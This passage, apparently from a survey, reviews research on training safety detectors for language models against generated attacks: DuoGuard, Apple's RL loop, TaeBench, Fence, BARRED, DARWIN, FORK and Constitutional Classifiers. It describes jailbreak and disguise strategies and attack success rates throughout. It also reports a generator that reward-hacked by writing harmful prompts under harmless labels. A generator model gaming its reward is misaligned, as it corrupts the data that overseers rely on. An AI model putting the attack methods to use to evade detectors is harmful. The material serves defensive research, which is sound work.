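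DuoGuard did well for such a small detector. It had the higher average in both languages and took 16 milliseconds per text, compared with 59 for Llama Guard 3.

DuoGuard's lead may come more from the choice of seed data than from the competition between generator and detector. The seed data includes the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so DuoGuard learned from examples labelled under the same policies as the test examples. It also contains several collections of toxic comments, and RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, accounts for more than 60% of the English lead. On the other three English sets, DuoGuard averages 67.2 and Llama Guard 3 averages 69.3.

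In the published algorithm, the generator writes the first batch of new prompts before it has had any training on the detector's mistakes, so that training could have helped only from the second round onwards. The first round already brought substantial gains in all three languages other than English, and the scores had converged by the second round. The early gains must therefore have come from adding the prompts that an ordinary language model wrote and the detector misclassified.

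Much of that early gain may come from a better balance of languages. The first batch of generated data was 13% English, 27% French, 35% German and 24% Spanish. In a separate experiment without any generated text, adding the French seed data to the English was enough to raise the detector's F1 on the French version of the OpenAI set from 51.3 to 65.2. F1 also rose by 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, although the training data contained neither language.

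Deng and colleagues do not report a direct test of the loop, which would compare a trained generator with an untrained one that writes the same number of prompts, and both with a plain translation of the seed data. They did show that the final dataset is useful for training other detectors. After training on it, a 1-billion-parameter model from another family reached an English average of 75.7, and a larger model from DuoGuard's own family reached 76.2. However, they did not train these two models on the seed data alone, so the contribution of the generated prompts is again unknown.

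Results from a wider range of languages are less favourable. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists DuoGuard as supporting 29 languages because its underlying language model does, but its safety training covered only four. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard on six existing multilingual test sets. Its average F1 was 0.58, slightly below Llama Guard 3 8B at 0.60.

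Zhao and colleagues also built a new test from AI regulations in 13 language settings, eight of which are outside DuoGuard's training languages. DuoGuard flagged 21% of the harmful prompts that they had worded as plausible professional enquiries, and 18% after they added text designed to mislead detectors. It missed most of these prompts even without the added text, which suggests that the text was not the main problem. Among replies, DuoGuard flagged 2% of the harmful ones and 11% of the harmless ones.

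These figures are low partly because some of the test's rules concern the duties of AI developers, which DuoGuard's training categories do not cover, and partly because the replies were deliberately borderline. Several well-known detectors did as badly or worse on the altered prompts, including Llama Guard 3 8B at 5% and the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen model at 3%. Still, the results provide no evidence that training against a generator made DuoGuard robust to other kinds of attack. Bo Li worked on both DuoGuard and this test, and Zhao and colleagues were presenting their own competing detector.

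### A second loop, at Apple

Ilin and colleagues at Apple tried a similar loop with a 300-million-parameter prompt detector in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They report results before and after reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to see what the reward contributed.

The researchers first trained the detector on three public collections of prompts and computed its loss on every training example. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many probably had wrong labels, and kept the remaining examples with an above-average loss. They then trained a generator with 7 billion parameters on these "hard but learnable" prompts and used it to write 10,000 new ones for the detector to train on. At this stage, the generator only imitated difficult examples and received no reward.

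The researchers then used the detector's loss as a reward. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of the batch from each text's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then makes texts with positive results more likely and texts with negative results less likely, and applies a small penalty for moving away from the previous generator.

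The table shows how the detector performed on ToxicChat, the test set that Ilin and colleagues most wanted to improve on.

| Additional training data | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Prompts after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Prompts after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

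Imitating hard examples raised the AUPRC but lowered F1, which depends on a single threshold. The detector had become better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold no longer suited the new scores. Choosing a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1.

Reinforcement learning brought no such benefit. After one round, both measures were slightly lower than with imitation alone, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the researchers report no margins of error. After two rounds, the AUPRC was below its starting value, so the detector ranked prompts worse than it did without the generated ones.

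Ilin and colleagues nevertheless say that their approaches "surpassed previous results" on ToxicChat, HarmBench and WildGuard. Their own figures support this only in part:

- On ToxicChat, the best earlier detector in their comparison had an F1 of 0.669 and an AUPRC of 0.755. The detector without generated prompts beat it only on F1, and the one with prompts from the fine-tuned generator beat it only on AUPRC.
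- On WildGuard, the small detector had an F1 of 0.829 after training on the original data alone, compared with 0.758 for the earlier detector. It was ahead before any generator was involved.
- On HarmBench, the researchers' version of the test set contains only harmful prompts. Every flag is then correct, so any detector gets a perfect AUPRC of 1. The earlier detector's 0.90 must come from a version that also contains harmless texts, and the two figures are not comparable.

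The best ToxicChat results in the paper came from a simpler method. The researchers generated a large set of prompts without any reward and kept only those that resembled real ToxicChat examples. Training on these gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPRC of 0.79. This method had an advantage because it used real ToxicChat examples to choose the training data.

The gains from the fine-tuned generator levelled off after one round. *FORK* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a loop of four attacker updates and four guardrail updates. The guardrail improved mostly in the early rounds, and the average attack success rate then stayed between 33% and 38%. Those figures come from the cases used in training, so they don't measure how well the guardrail would do on new attacks.

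### How the generator earned reward with wrong labels

Ilin and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to help, so they read the generated prompts to see why it hadn't. They found that the generator often wrote harmful text when asked for harmless text, and vice versa. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

This happens because the reward depends on the detector's loss, which compares the detector's verdict with the label the program asked for. The loss is high when the detector misjudges a text, but also when it correctly judges a text that doesn't match that label. The second case usually earns a higher reward. In the hypothetical batch below, the program has asked for four harmless prompts. The last column shows the reward when another check sets it to zero for any text that doesn't match the requested label.

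| What the generator writes | Detector's probability of "harmless" | Reward | GRPO result | GRPO result with a label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question about cooking | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.82 | −0.57 |
| Harmless question about medicine | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Harmless question about a crime novel | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.12 | 1.69 |
| Harmful request | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.67 | −0.87 |

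The question about the crime novel is the detector's only real mistake, and it is the kind of prompt the developer wants. Without the label check, the question's result is negative because the mislabelled request has raised the average. Training therefore makes the generator less likely to produce the question and more likely to produce the mislabelled request. The developer then adds that harmful request to the detector's training data as an example of harmless text, and the detector learns to let such requests through.

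This diagnosis fits the falling scores, but there is little evidence for it. Ilin and colleagues did not count how many prompts had the wrong label. Of the five supposedly harmless prompts they print, one asks how to manipulate people, but others are ordinary requests on sensitive subjects, such as a history project about the causes of mass shootings, and are legitimate tests for false alarms. Repeated training on a narrow range of prompts could also have contributed to the decline.

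The setup did little to stop the generator from changing the label. Its instruction for harmless prompts asked only for a prompt that sounds as if a person wrote it, while DuoGuard's generator starts from a seed text whose label is known. Deng and colleagues also built a label check into their preference pairs. A prompt that fools the detector counts as the better of a pair only if its apparent harmfulness matches the seed's label. A prompt that fools the detector by having the wrong label can appear only as the worse one, so training pushes the generator away from such prompts. This may be why they report no comparable decline, although the quality of the check limits the quality of the generator.

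Some of the Apple generators also stopped producing readable text and instead produced strings of hash signs, long runs of the word "and", or programming comments that repeated the same sentence with small changes. Ilin and colleagues say this can happen when the generator drifts too far from the original language model or when a few extremely large updates wreck its weights. Both problems appeared quickly with two less constrained methods of reinforcement learning, PPO and REINFORCE, when most texts in a batch earned similar rewards. Hu and colleagues had used a version of PPO successfully for RADAR, but with the extra term for varied output.

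This collapse is more severe than mode collapse in a GAN, where the few kinds of output can still be good samples. A string of hash signs is neither a harmful request nor a useful harmless one. Ilin and colleagues say an undertrained detector makes the problem worse, because the generator can earn reward with trivial texts and the detector overfits to them. They recommend training the detector for at least three passes over its data before using it to reward the generator.

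A label check blocks one way of earning undeserved reward but can leave others open. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) concerns detectors of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. Its generator also earned reward for supposed hallucinations that contained no error, so the researchers added two checks that an error was present. The generator then began to write trivial or meaningless answers or refuse to answer, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty for this.

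## Keeping generated test cases realistic and correctly labelled

A detector's mistake on an altered text counts only if the text's original label is still correct. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls such a text valid and treats naturalness as a separate criterion. An insult rewritten as a fluent compliment is invalid, however natural it sounds. A badly scrambled insult may still be valid, but it shows little about how the detector would perform on a service whose users would never send such text.

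Invalid test cases never expose a real weakness, but unnatural ones can, because an attacker may deliberately send text that looks odd.

### What wrong labels do to the results

Suppose a tester makes one altered version of each of 2,000 harmful prompts, and a prompt detector lets 1,000 of the altered versions through. People then read those 1,000 and find that 30% are no longer harmful.

| | Without the label check | With the label check |
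|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1,000 | 700 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 35% |
| Texts added to the training data as "harmful" | 1,000 | 700 |
| Harmless texts among them | 300 | 0 |

The unchecked test overstates the attack success rate by 15 percentage points, and retraining on its results leaves the detector less accurate. If the 300 harmless texts are angry but acceptable complaints, and the original training data has 100 similar complaints labelled correctly, then three-quarters of such complaints in the combined data are labelled "harmful". The retrained detector is therefore likely to flag new complaints of this kind.

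A retest on the same 1,000 texts would hide the damage because it would reuse the wrong labels. A detector that flagged every text would appear to have no weaknesses left, despite 300 false alarms, while one that judged every text correctly would appear to miss 30%. Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Apple's generator wrote harmful prompts when asked for harmless ones, and training on such errors teaches a detector to let harmful content through.

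Generated texts need to be realistic as well as correctly labelled. If every scrambled text in the training data is harmful, the detector can learn to flag any scrambled text.

A 30% error rate is plausible for automatic edits. In tests on pairs of questions, *AdvExpander* (2020) found that people gave the correct label to only 71.5% of the texts from one word-swapping method, mostly because its synonyms were poor. People who swap words by hand also change labels. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to fool a sentiment classifier. They succeeded about half the time, but other readers judged that only 58% of the successful texts kept their original sentiment. Neither experiment involved harmful content.

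### Filtering 940,000 altered comments

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) measured the problem for toxicity detectors. They ran 25 attack recipes, each a combination of permitted edits, constraints and a search method, against three detectors they had trained on Wikipedia comments and tweets. This produced 936,742 altered texts. One valid example replaced "imbecile" with "knucklehead", while an invalid one changed the "incompetent idiots" running a city to "capable geeks".

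The researchers then filtered the texts in four steps, and people rated a sample of 200 at each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Share of the original | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 51% | 89% | 82% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 45% | 89% | 81% |
| After a naturalness check | 401,782 | 43% | 88% | 85% |
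| After a toxicity check | 264,672 | 28% | 94% | 86% |

Filtering kept only 28% of the texts, but more than two-thirds of those removed were duplicates. The raw labels were also more accurate than the 28% figure would suggest, since people judged 89% of the raw texts toxic.

The toxicity check kept a text only if a language model and a fine-tuned toxicity classifier both classified it as toxic. It removed 34% of the texts that reached it, although people had judged only 12% of a sample taken before the check to be non-toxic. If the samples people judged are representative, about three-quarters of the texts it removed were still toxic. Both models in the check are detectors, so they tend to discard toxic texts that detectors miss, which are the most useful ones for a stress test. The remaining texts are more accurately labelled but probably easier to detect.

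Zhu and colleagues next ran four other detectors on the filtered texts. The table gives results for the Wikipedia comments. The last column covers 1,575 harmless comments that the researchers altered and filtered in a similar way.

| Detector | Original toxic comments missed | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24% | 22% | 33% |
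| Llama Guard | 44% | 77% | 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | not reported | 9% | 60% |

Llama Guard missed 44% of the unaltered toxic comments, perhaps because its policy does not cover ordinary rudeness. Part of its 77% miss rate on the altered comments may therefore reflect a different definition of toxicity. NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic comments, 9%, but flagged most of the altered harmless ones. People judged about 6% of the filtered texts non-toxic, so up to two-thirds of NeMo Guardrails' misses could be correct verdicts.

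Finally, the researchers retrained two detectors, one based on DistilBERT (a small text encoder) and the other on Detoxify. They tested both on altered comments held out from training. Each pair of figures below gives the share of altered toxic comments missed, then the share of altered harmless comments flagged.

| Training data | DistilBERT | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments only | 75% / 56% | 54% / 2% |
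| With unfiltered altered toxic comments | 17% / 76% | 23% / 24% |
| With filtered altered toxic comments | 15% / 75% | 23% / 23% |
| With filtered comments, toxic and harmless in balance | 16% / 53% | 23% / 4% |

Retraining on filtered examples gave almost the same results as retraining on an equal number of unfiltered ones, probably because filtering raised the share of correct labels by only about six percentage points. Filtering might have helped more in a set with 30% wrong labels.

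The balance of labels mattered much more. Retraining on altered toxic comments made both detectors flag many more altered harmless ones, whether or not the researchers had filtered the data. The detectors had apparently learned to treat the alterations as a sign of toxicity. Adding altered harmless comments, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, removed nearly all of the increase. These harmless comments were hard to obtain because only 4% of the 102,667 raw ones passed the filters.

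### Written feedback on realism

In *Fence*, researchers at JPMorgan Chase revised the generator's instructions until its texts resembled real ones, instead of filtering the texts afterwards. They needed prompt detectors for two internal tools and had real user queries, but few that broke the tools' rules. One detector had to catch prompt injection in a search tool for financial reports, and the other had to catch off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot. "Harmful" here means against the tool's rules, so a question to the chatbot about cooking would count.

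Language models play all the roles in the loop:

1. The generator receives real, harmless queries and a written definition of the rule. It writes queries that break the rule, either from scratch or by altering the real ones.
2. The discriminator receives one real query and one generated query. It decides which is which and writes down its reasons.
3. The program sorts the reasons into features that gave the generated queries away and features that misled the discriminator.
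4. An optimiser rewrites the generator's instructions to suppress the first group of features and encourage the second.

The cycle stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the optimiser finds little left to improve. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout. Unlike the score from a GAN's discriminator, written reasons can identify a specific fault. For example, if the reason given is that the generated queries are longer and more polite than real ones, the optimiser can instruct the generator to write short, blunt queries.

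The discriminator's original instructions restricted it to features such as language patterns and coherence. The researchers also tried letting the optimiser revise these instructions. After one revision, the instructions described the discriminator as a "content safety expert" and stated that real queries were safe and synthetic ones harmful.

This drift happened because all the real queries were harmless and all the synthetic ones were harmful, so a discriminator could separate them perfectly by judging safety. Its reasons would then have been useless for improving realism. It would have identified each generated query by its violation, and the optimiser would have instructed the generator to remove that violation. The generator could then have written harmless queries for the "harmful" half of the training data. The researchers therefore froze the discriminator's instructions and optimised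 only the generator's.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on equal numbers of real harmless queries and generated harmful ones, with 500 of each for prompt injection and 250 of each for off-topic questions. The test sets contained only real queries that people had labelled. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful queries and one for finding harmless ones.

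| Training data for the detector | Prompt injection, macro F1 | Prompt injection, accuracy | Off-topic, macro F1 | Off-topic, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| One pass of the generator, no feedback | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The scores in the last row match those of a detector that never flags anything. On off-topic questions, one-pass data barely improved macro F1, while the full loop clearly improved it. The resulting detector was still weak, with slightly lower accuracy than one that never flags a query.

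The test sets were small. The prompt-injection set had 467 harmless and 114 harmful queries, and the off-topic set had 154 and 46. The three-point differences in accuracy between the full loop and one pass amount to about 17 queries in the first set and 6 in the second, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results favour the feedback loop but are weak evidence of how much it helps.

The confound that made the discriminator drift also affects the finished detector. Every harmful training example came from a language model and every harmless one from a person, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. This can explain the test results only up to a point, because a detector that relied only on machine style would have missed harmful queries written by people. More realistic training data contains fewer signs of machine writing, which may be one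 reason the full loop did better. The researchers could have reduced the confound further by generating harmless queries too.

This kind of shortcut is common in prompt detectors. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections of prompts, most of them entirely harmful or entirely harmless. On new prompts from the same collections, one probe had an area under the curve of 0.996. When Fomin tested it on collections left out of training, the average over the pooled results fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Detectors also did worse on unfamiliar collections that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so separating the labels by source makes the shortcut easier but is not its only cause.

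### Checking labels by debate

A developer can avoid the confound in *Fence* by having a language model write both the harmful and the harmless examples. Mazza and Levi (2026) of the start-up Plurai did this in *BARRED*, mainly to train detectors that check a chatbot's replies against its company's own rules. The program picks a label at random and asks a language model for a borderline example with that label and an argument for the label. Borderline examples are useful for training but easy to mislabel.

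An "advocate" then defends the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges each give a verdict, read the other arguments and may change their verdicts in a second round. The program accepts the example if both judges agree with the intended label. Otherwise, the generator revises the example to address their objections, and the program discards it if repeated revisions fail.

In one comparison, a detector trained on examples that had passed the debate was 85% accurate on human-curated test cases, compared with 58% when the examples were not checked and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Mazza and Levi attribute the last result to the model's tendency to confirm its first judgement. They did not test two judges without an advocate or a second round, so the gain may come from having a second opinion rather than from the debate.

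Revision can also make an example easier. One rule required a chatbot to respond in a set way when a customer repeated the same message three times. The generator wrote three questions about betting payouts that sounded alike but differed in meaning, and the judges could not agree whether they were repetitions. In the revised version, one of the three questions was about cashing out early, which made the label much clearer but removed the difficult distinction.

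The generator, the advocate and both judges were all the same model, GPT-5-mini, so they could all misunderstand a rule in the same way. When Mazza and Levi asked GPT-5-mini to detect health advice directly, it was 94% accurate on synthetic test cases but only 73% accurate on human-curated ones. The best detector trained on its debated examples did better on both, with 99% and 89%. Because both models were less accurate on the human-curated cases, a developer should not rely on synthetic tests alone.

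### Replies that resemble production data

Reply detectors have another realism problem: they read text from language models but often train on text written by people. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, addressed this for an IBM reply detector that flags health advice. They gave a language model a human-written text and asked which question might have produced it. They then had the model answer that question to produce a text on a similar subject in the style of a real reply.

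The new replies often did not keep the label of the original text. Among replies that started from advice, only 54% from one collection and 18% from another still contained advice, so copying the old labels would have mislabelled the rest.

Cheng and colleagues relabelled the replies with little human work. An existing detector sorted them by predicted label, and a program grouped similar ones into clusters. A person labelled the most central reply in each cluster, and the program gave that label to the rest of the cluster. In a manual check of two replies per cluster, between 87.5% and 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the collection. Most of the errors were medical facts labelled as advice, so even the 54% and 18% may be slightly too high.

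The best detector trained on this data was 85.3% accurate on a test set of 402 texts, compared with 81.3% for one trained only on the human-written originals. But on 5,000 real production texts, the lowest false positive rate, 0.70%, came from a version that was only 75.6% accurate on the test set. The best detector had a rate of 2.86%, and the one trained only on human-written texts had a rate of 3.88%. Only eight of the production texts contained health advice, too few to measure recall, so a detector could have done well on this comparison by flagging almost nothing.

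### When the judge is wrong

Testers often use a judge model, a language model or classifier that decides in place of a person whether a text is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that assess models' replies. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in five ways, kept the replies that one judge had called harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. According to the printed counts, people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the percentages beside them are reversed. If the counts are right, the judge was wrong about nearly four in five of these replies.

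The researchers then gave four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because harmful replies often scored no higher than harmless ones. The subset was unusually difficult because the first judge had already removed obvious refusals, so the four would presumably do better on the full set of replies. But a tester who counts successful attacks looks only at the replies a judge has flagged, so errors on this subset distort the count.

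When a judge mislabels harmless replies as harmful, it inflates the success rate most for attacks that make many attempts. If an attack collects thousands of replies to one request, a single mislabelled reply is enough to record a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

Judges also make the opposite error, labelling harmful text as safe. When Eiras and colleagues had harmful replies rewritten as stories, ShieldGemma missed 70% of them, up from 50% before the rewriting. A tester who used ShieldGemma to check labels would throw away most of these valid cases.

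Asking several judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the other judges had got wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the apparent success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. For the 2,000 altered prompts above, people confirmed 70% of the 1,000 apparent misses, so the success rate fell from 50% to 35%. A tester can estimate that share from a random sample. If people read 200 of the apparent misses and confirm 140, the corrected success rate is 35%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A judge's precision varies with the attack and the model, so the tester needs a separate sample for each combination.

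## Retraining the detector over repeated rounds

Retraining a detector on its mistakes is simple once they have correct labels. Fixing those mistakes without causing new ones is harder, because the detector can catch more attacks by flagging more text of every kind, including harmless text.

### The adversarial training objective

Let x be a labelled text, y its correct label, and x̃ a disguised version of x that keeps the same label. Adversarial training adjusts the detector's weights θ to minimise

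E[−log p_θ(y | x̃) − λ log p_θ(y | x)]

Here p_θ is the probability the detector gives to the correct label, and E is the average over the training texts. The number λ sets how much the original texts count compared with the disguised ones. Ideally, x̃ would be the label-preserving version with the highest loss. No program can search every possible version, so developers use one that fools the detector, or the last one they tried.

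Suppose the detector gives "harmful" a probability of 0.95 for a plainly worded harmful request but only 0.20 for a disguised version. The losses are 0.05 and 1.61, so the disguised version drives nearly all of the change in training. An update might raise 0.20 to 0.60 but lower 0.95 to 0.50, which reduces the loss on the disguised request by 1.10 and increases the loss on the original by 0.64. With λ = 1 the total loss falls, so training would favour this update even though the probability for the plainly worded request drops to 0.50. With λ = 2 the total loss rises.

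The formula still leaves the developer to decide whether to collect the disguised texts once or generate new ones against each version of the detector, whether to disguise harmless texts as well, and when a new version is good enough to release.

### Fixed and fresh attacks

*DARWIN* compares several answers to these questions while training a prompt detector called DARWIN-Guard. The detector started as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and went through 20 rounds of retraining with λ = 1. Each round continued from the previous version, whereas DuoGuard's developers retrained from scratch.

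In each round, a program disguises harmful and harmless prompts with strategies from a pool that grows from 50 to 200 during training. It tries up to 20 times per prompt and stops at the first version that the current detector mislabels. A separate language model discards any version that changes the task or its correct label. The detector then trains on 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the originals of both. The 20 rounds use 10,000 examples in total, less than 1% of the number the Qwen Team used to train the original detector.

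The table shows average recall on nine public sets of harmful prompts. The retrained versions all used the same number of examples.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, before retraining | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks, made with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
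| Fresh attacks, growing pool that ignores the detector's verdicts | 91.7% |
| Fresh attacks, growing pool that adapts to the detector's verdicts (DARWIN-Guard) | 95.0% |

Almost half of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of attacks, which takes the fewest resources. Generating fresh attacks from the same 200 strategies added 2.9 percentage points, and letting the pool grow in response to the detector added another 2.5. Fresh attacks probably help because after a few rounds the detector handles most of a fixed set correctly and has little left to learn from it.

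The average also depends heavily on one test set, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. That increase accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain. On HarmBench and JBB-Behaviors, the original detector already caught 98% of the harmful prompts, so recall on these sets could hardly improve.

Testing on held-out attacks gives better evidence that the detector generalizes. The researchers kept whole families of disguises out of training, grouping them by how they work rather than how they are worded. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful prompts and kept only the results that were still harmful. The detector version saved when the pool held 50 strategies missed 54% of these prompts, while the version saved at 200 strategies missed 26%. When the pool grew without using the detector's verdicts, the final version missed 38%, and when the pool stayed at 50 strategies,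 it missed 49%.

A miss rate of 26% is still high for prompts that nobody had adapted to the detector. The researchers generated this set once and gave every version the same prompts. In a separate test that allowed up to 60 tries per harmful prompt, the pool of 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of prompts against the detector saved at 50. Later versions resisted earlier pools better, so retraining did not simply replace what the detector had learned before. However, newly developed attacks still got through.

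### Harmless text in disguise

Another experiment with DARWIN-Guard shows that recall alone can't establish whether retraining worked. The researchers first removed the disguised harmless prompts from training, then removed all harmless prompts. They measured the benign pass rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the detector lets through, or 100% minus the false positive rate. They used two datasets: PIQA, which consists of questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign, which contains harmless requests on the same sensitive topics as a matching set of harmful ones.

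| Training data | Pass rate on PIQA | Pass rate on JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Recall rose in both reduced versions. A developer looking only at recall would have preferred the version trained without harmless text, even though it blocked three-quarters of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign and two-fifths of ordinary household questions.

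Without disguised harmless prompts to train on, the detector can learn to treat the disguise itself as the sign of harm, as the toxicity detectors in *TaeBench* did. This explanation fits JBB-Benign less well, because its prompts are not disguised. The detector seems to have become more likely to flag prompts in general. On PIQA, the format may have contributed, since the researchers put each question and its possible answers in one prompt, which is not how people usually write.

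The finished detector still blocks one in five harmless requests in JBB-Benign, although the best competing detector in the comparison blocks two in five. Part of that lead may come from the training data. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that sound risky, and JBB-Benign tests the same kind of judgement. The researchers also report that the detector allows nearly 100% of the prompts in six ordinary question sets, but these cover subjects such as school science and arithmetic, which a detector should rarely block.

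The developers produced all of these results themselves, and *DARWIN* cites no independent replication of the advantage over a fixed attack set, the improvement on held-out attacks or the effect of disguised harmless text. It lists a single random seed and gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so the gaps of two or three points between training methods could partly be chance. The effect of disguised harmless text is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The researchers have published the code and the trained detector, so anyone can check the detector's scores, but checking the comparison between methods requires repeating the training.

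### Gains that flatten

Twenty rounds may also be more than a developer needs. *FORK*, from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of Oregon, followed a guardrail and an attacker through four updates each. The guardrail is a general language model that checks every action an AI agent proposes and every reply before it goes out, so it is closer to a reply detector than to a prompt detector. When it blocks something, it writes a message that helps the agent find an acceptable alternative, and the attacker can read this message too.

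Retraining here means revising the guardrail's library of written rules, without changing any weights. A language model makes the revisions after each round, based on what went wrong. One rule, for example, is to reject an action that was already rejected if it comes back in another form. The attacker, also a language model, has its own library and revises it in the same way.

The researchers ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on 65 training cases, each with one harmful goal and one harmless task. An attack succeeded if the harmful goal took effect within five tries. Averaged over all the attackers, the success rate fell from 51.0% for the initial guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed while under attack rose from 58.1% to 64.1% over the same two updates. Later updates did not improve either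 rate.

The guardrail had stopped improving, but updating the attacker still raised its success rate against each new version. The rate rose from 35.9% to 37.5% against the first updated guardrail, from 31.2% to 35.9% against the second, and from 37.5% to 39.1% against the third. With so few cases, these gains amount to about one, three and one additional successes.

These figures come from the cases that the guardrail learned from. On new tasks with the same language models, the attack success rate was 95.0% without a guardrail, 39.3% with the initial guardrail and 31.1% with the trained one. Training therefore lowered the rate by 8.2 points, less than half the 18.3-point drop on the training cases, although the two tests used different attackers. Most of the protection came from the instructions that the researchers wrote before any training.

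An untrained guardrail that always gave the same uninformative refusal did about as well against attacks, at 30.3%. The trained guardrail mainly improved usefulness, with the agent completing 68.4% of harmless tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% for the untrained one.

### Keeping earlier attackers

Improving a detector against the latest attack can bring back a weakness that an earlier round had fixed. A hypothetical example shows this with the attack success rates of two attackers against two guardrails.

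| | Guardrail 1 | Guardrail 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 20% | 60% |
| Attacker B | 50% | 10% |

Attacker A succeeds against guardrail 2 three times as often as before, but the guardrail looks like a large improvement if the developer tests only against the latest attacker, B.

*FORK* avoids this by keeping every earlier version and choosing training opponents from all of them. If M is the table of success rates, the researchers choose the mix of attackers x that solves

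max_x min_y xᵀMy

where y is a mix of guardrails. This is the mix of attackers that does best against the guardrails' best response. In the example it is half A and half B, which succeeds 35% of the time against either guardrail. Any other mix would do worse against one of them. The researchers also give every earlier version a small chance of selection, so that none disappears from training.

The strongest attacker varied by guardrail. The attacker from the third update was strongest against the three earliest guardrails, the one from the second update against the next, and the one from the fourth against the last. Training only against the latest opponent gave an attack success rate of 36.2% on new tasks, and training against an attacker that never improved gave 35.8%, compared with 31.1% for the full method. Both results are consistent with DARWIN-Guard's advantage over detectors trained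 against a fixed pool, but each figure comes from a single training run.

### Choosing a version to release

*FORK* released the guardrail from the second update and discarded the two later ones. The released version had the lowest average attack success rate, the lowest success rate against its strongest attacker, and the highest completion rate under attack. The newest version of a detector has been trained on the most attacks, but it is not necessarily the best.

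A fair comparison between versions has to hold the false positive rate constant. Retraining changes a detector's scores, so the old threshold can produce a different false positive rate in the new version. In this hypothetical example, the developer first keeps the old threshold and then raises it until the false positive rate is back at 1%.

| | Old version | New version, old threshold | New version, higher threshold |
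|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on fresh attacks | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Retraining appears to have raised recall by 20 percentage points at the old threshold, but the improvement is 8 points at the same false positive rate. The other 12 points come from flagging more text in general, and the developer could have obtained at least some of them by lowering the old version's threshold.

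Before releasing the new version, the developer should also test it on attacks from earlier rounds, on kinds of attack kept out of training, and on harmless texts disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. Setting limits for these tests in advance helps, because a developer who has already seen a large gain in recall will be tempted to accept more false alarms.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

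Anthropic's detectors for Claude are a deployed example of these choices. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a prompt detector and a reply detector to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted to prevent "universal jailbreaks", single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. An attack that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because carrying out a long technical process would require many such answers.

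The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and replies of both kinds. Programs then translate and paraphrase them and apply known attack methods, while another model generates new attacks. If the developers find a gap, they can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

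The reply detector scores the answer as it appears, and its training gradually changes to match this use. Training counts each token's score separately at first and later counts the highest score so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop an answer.

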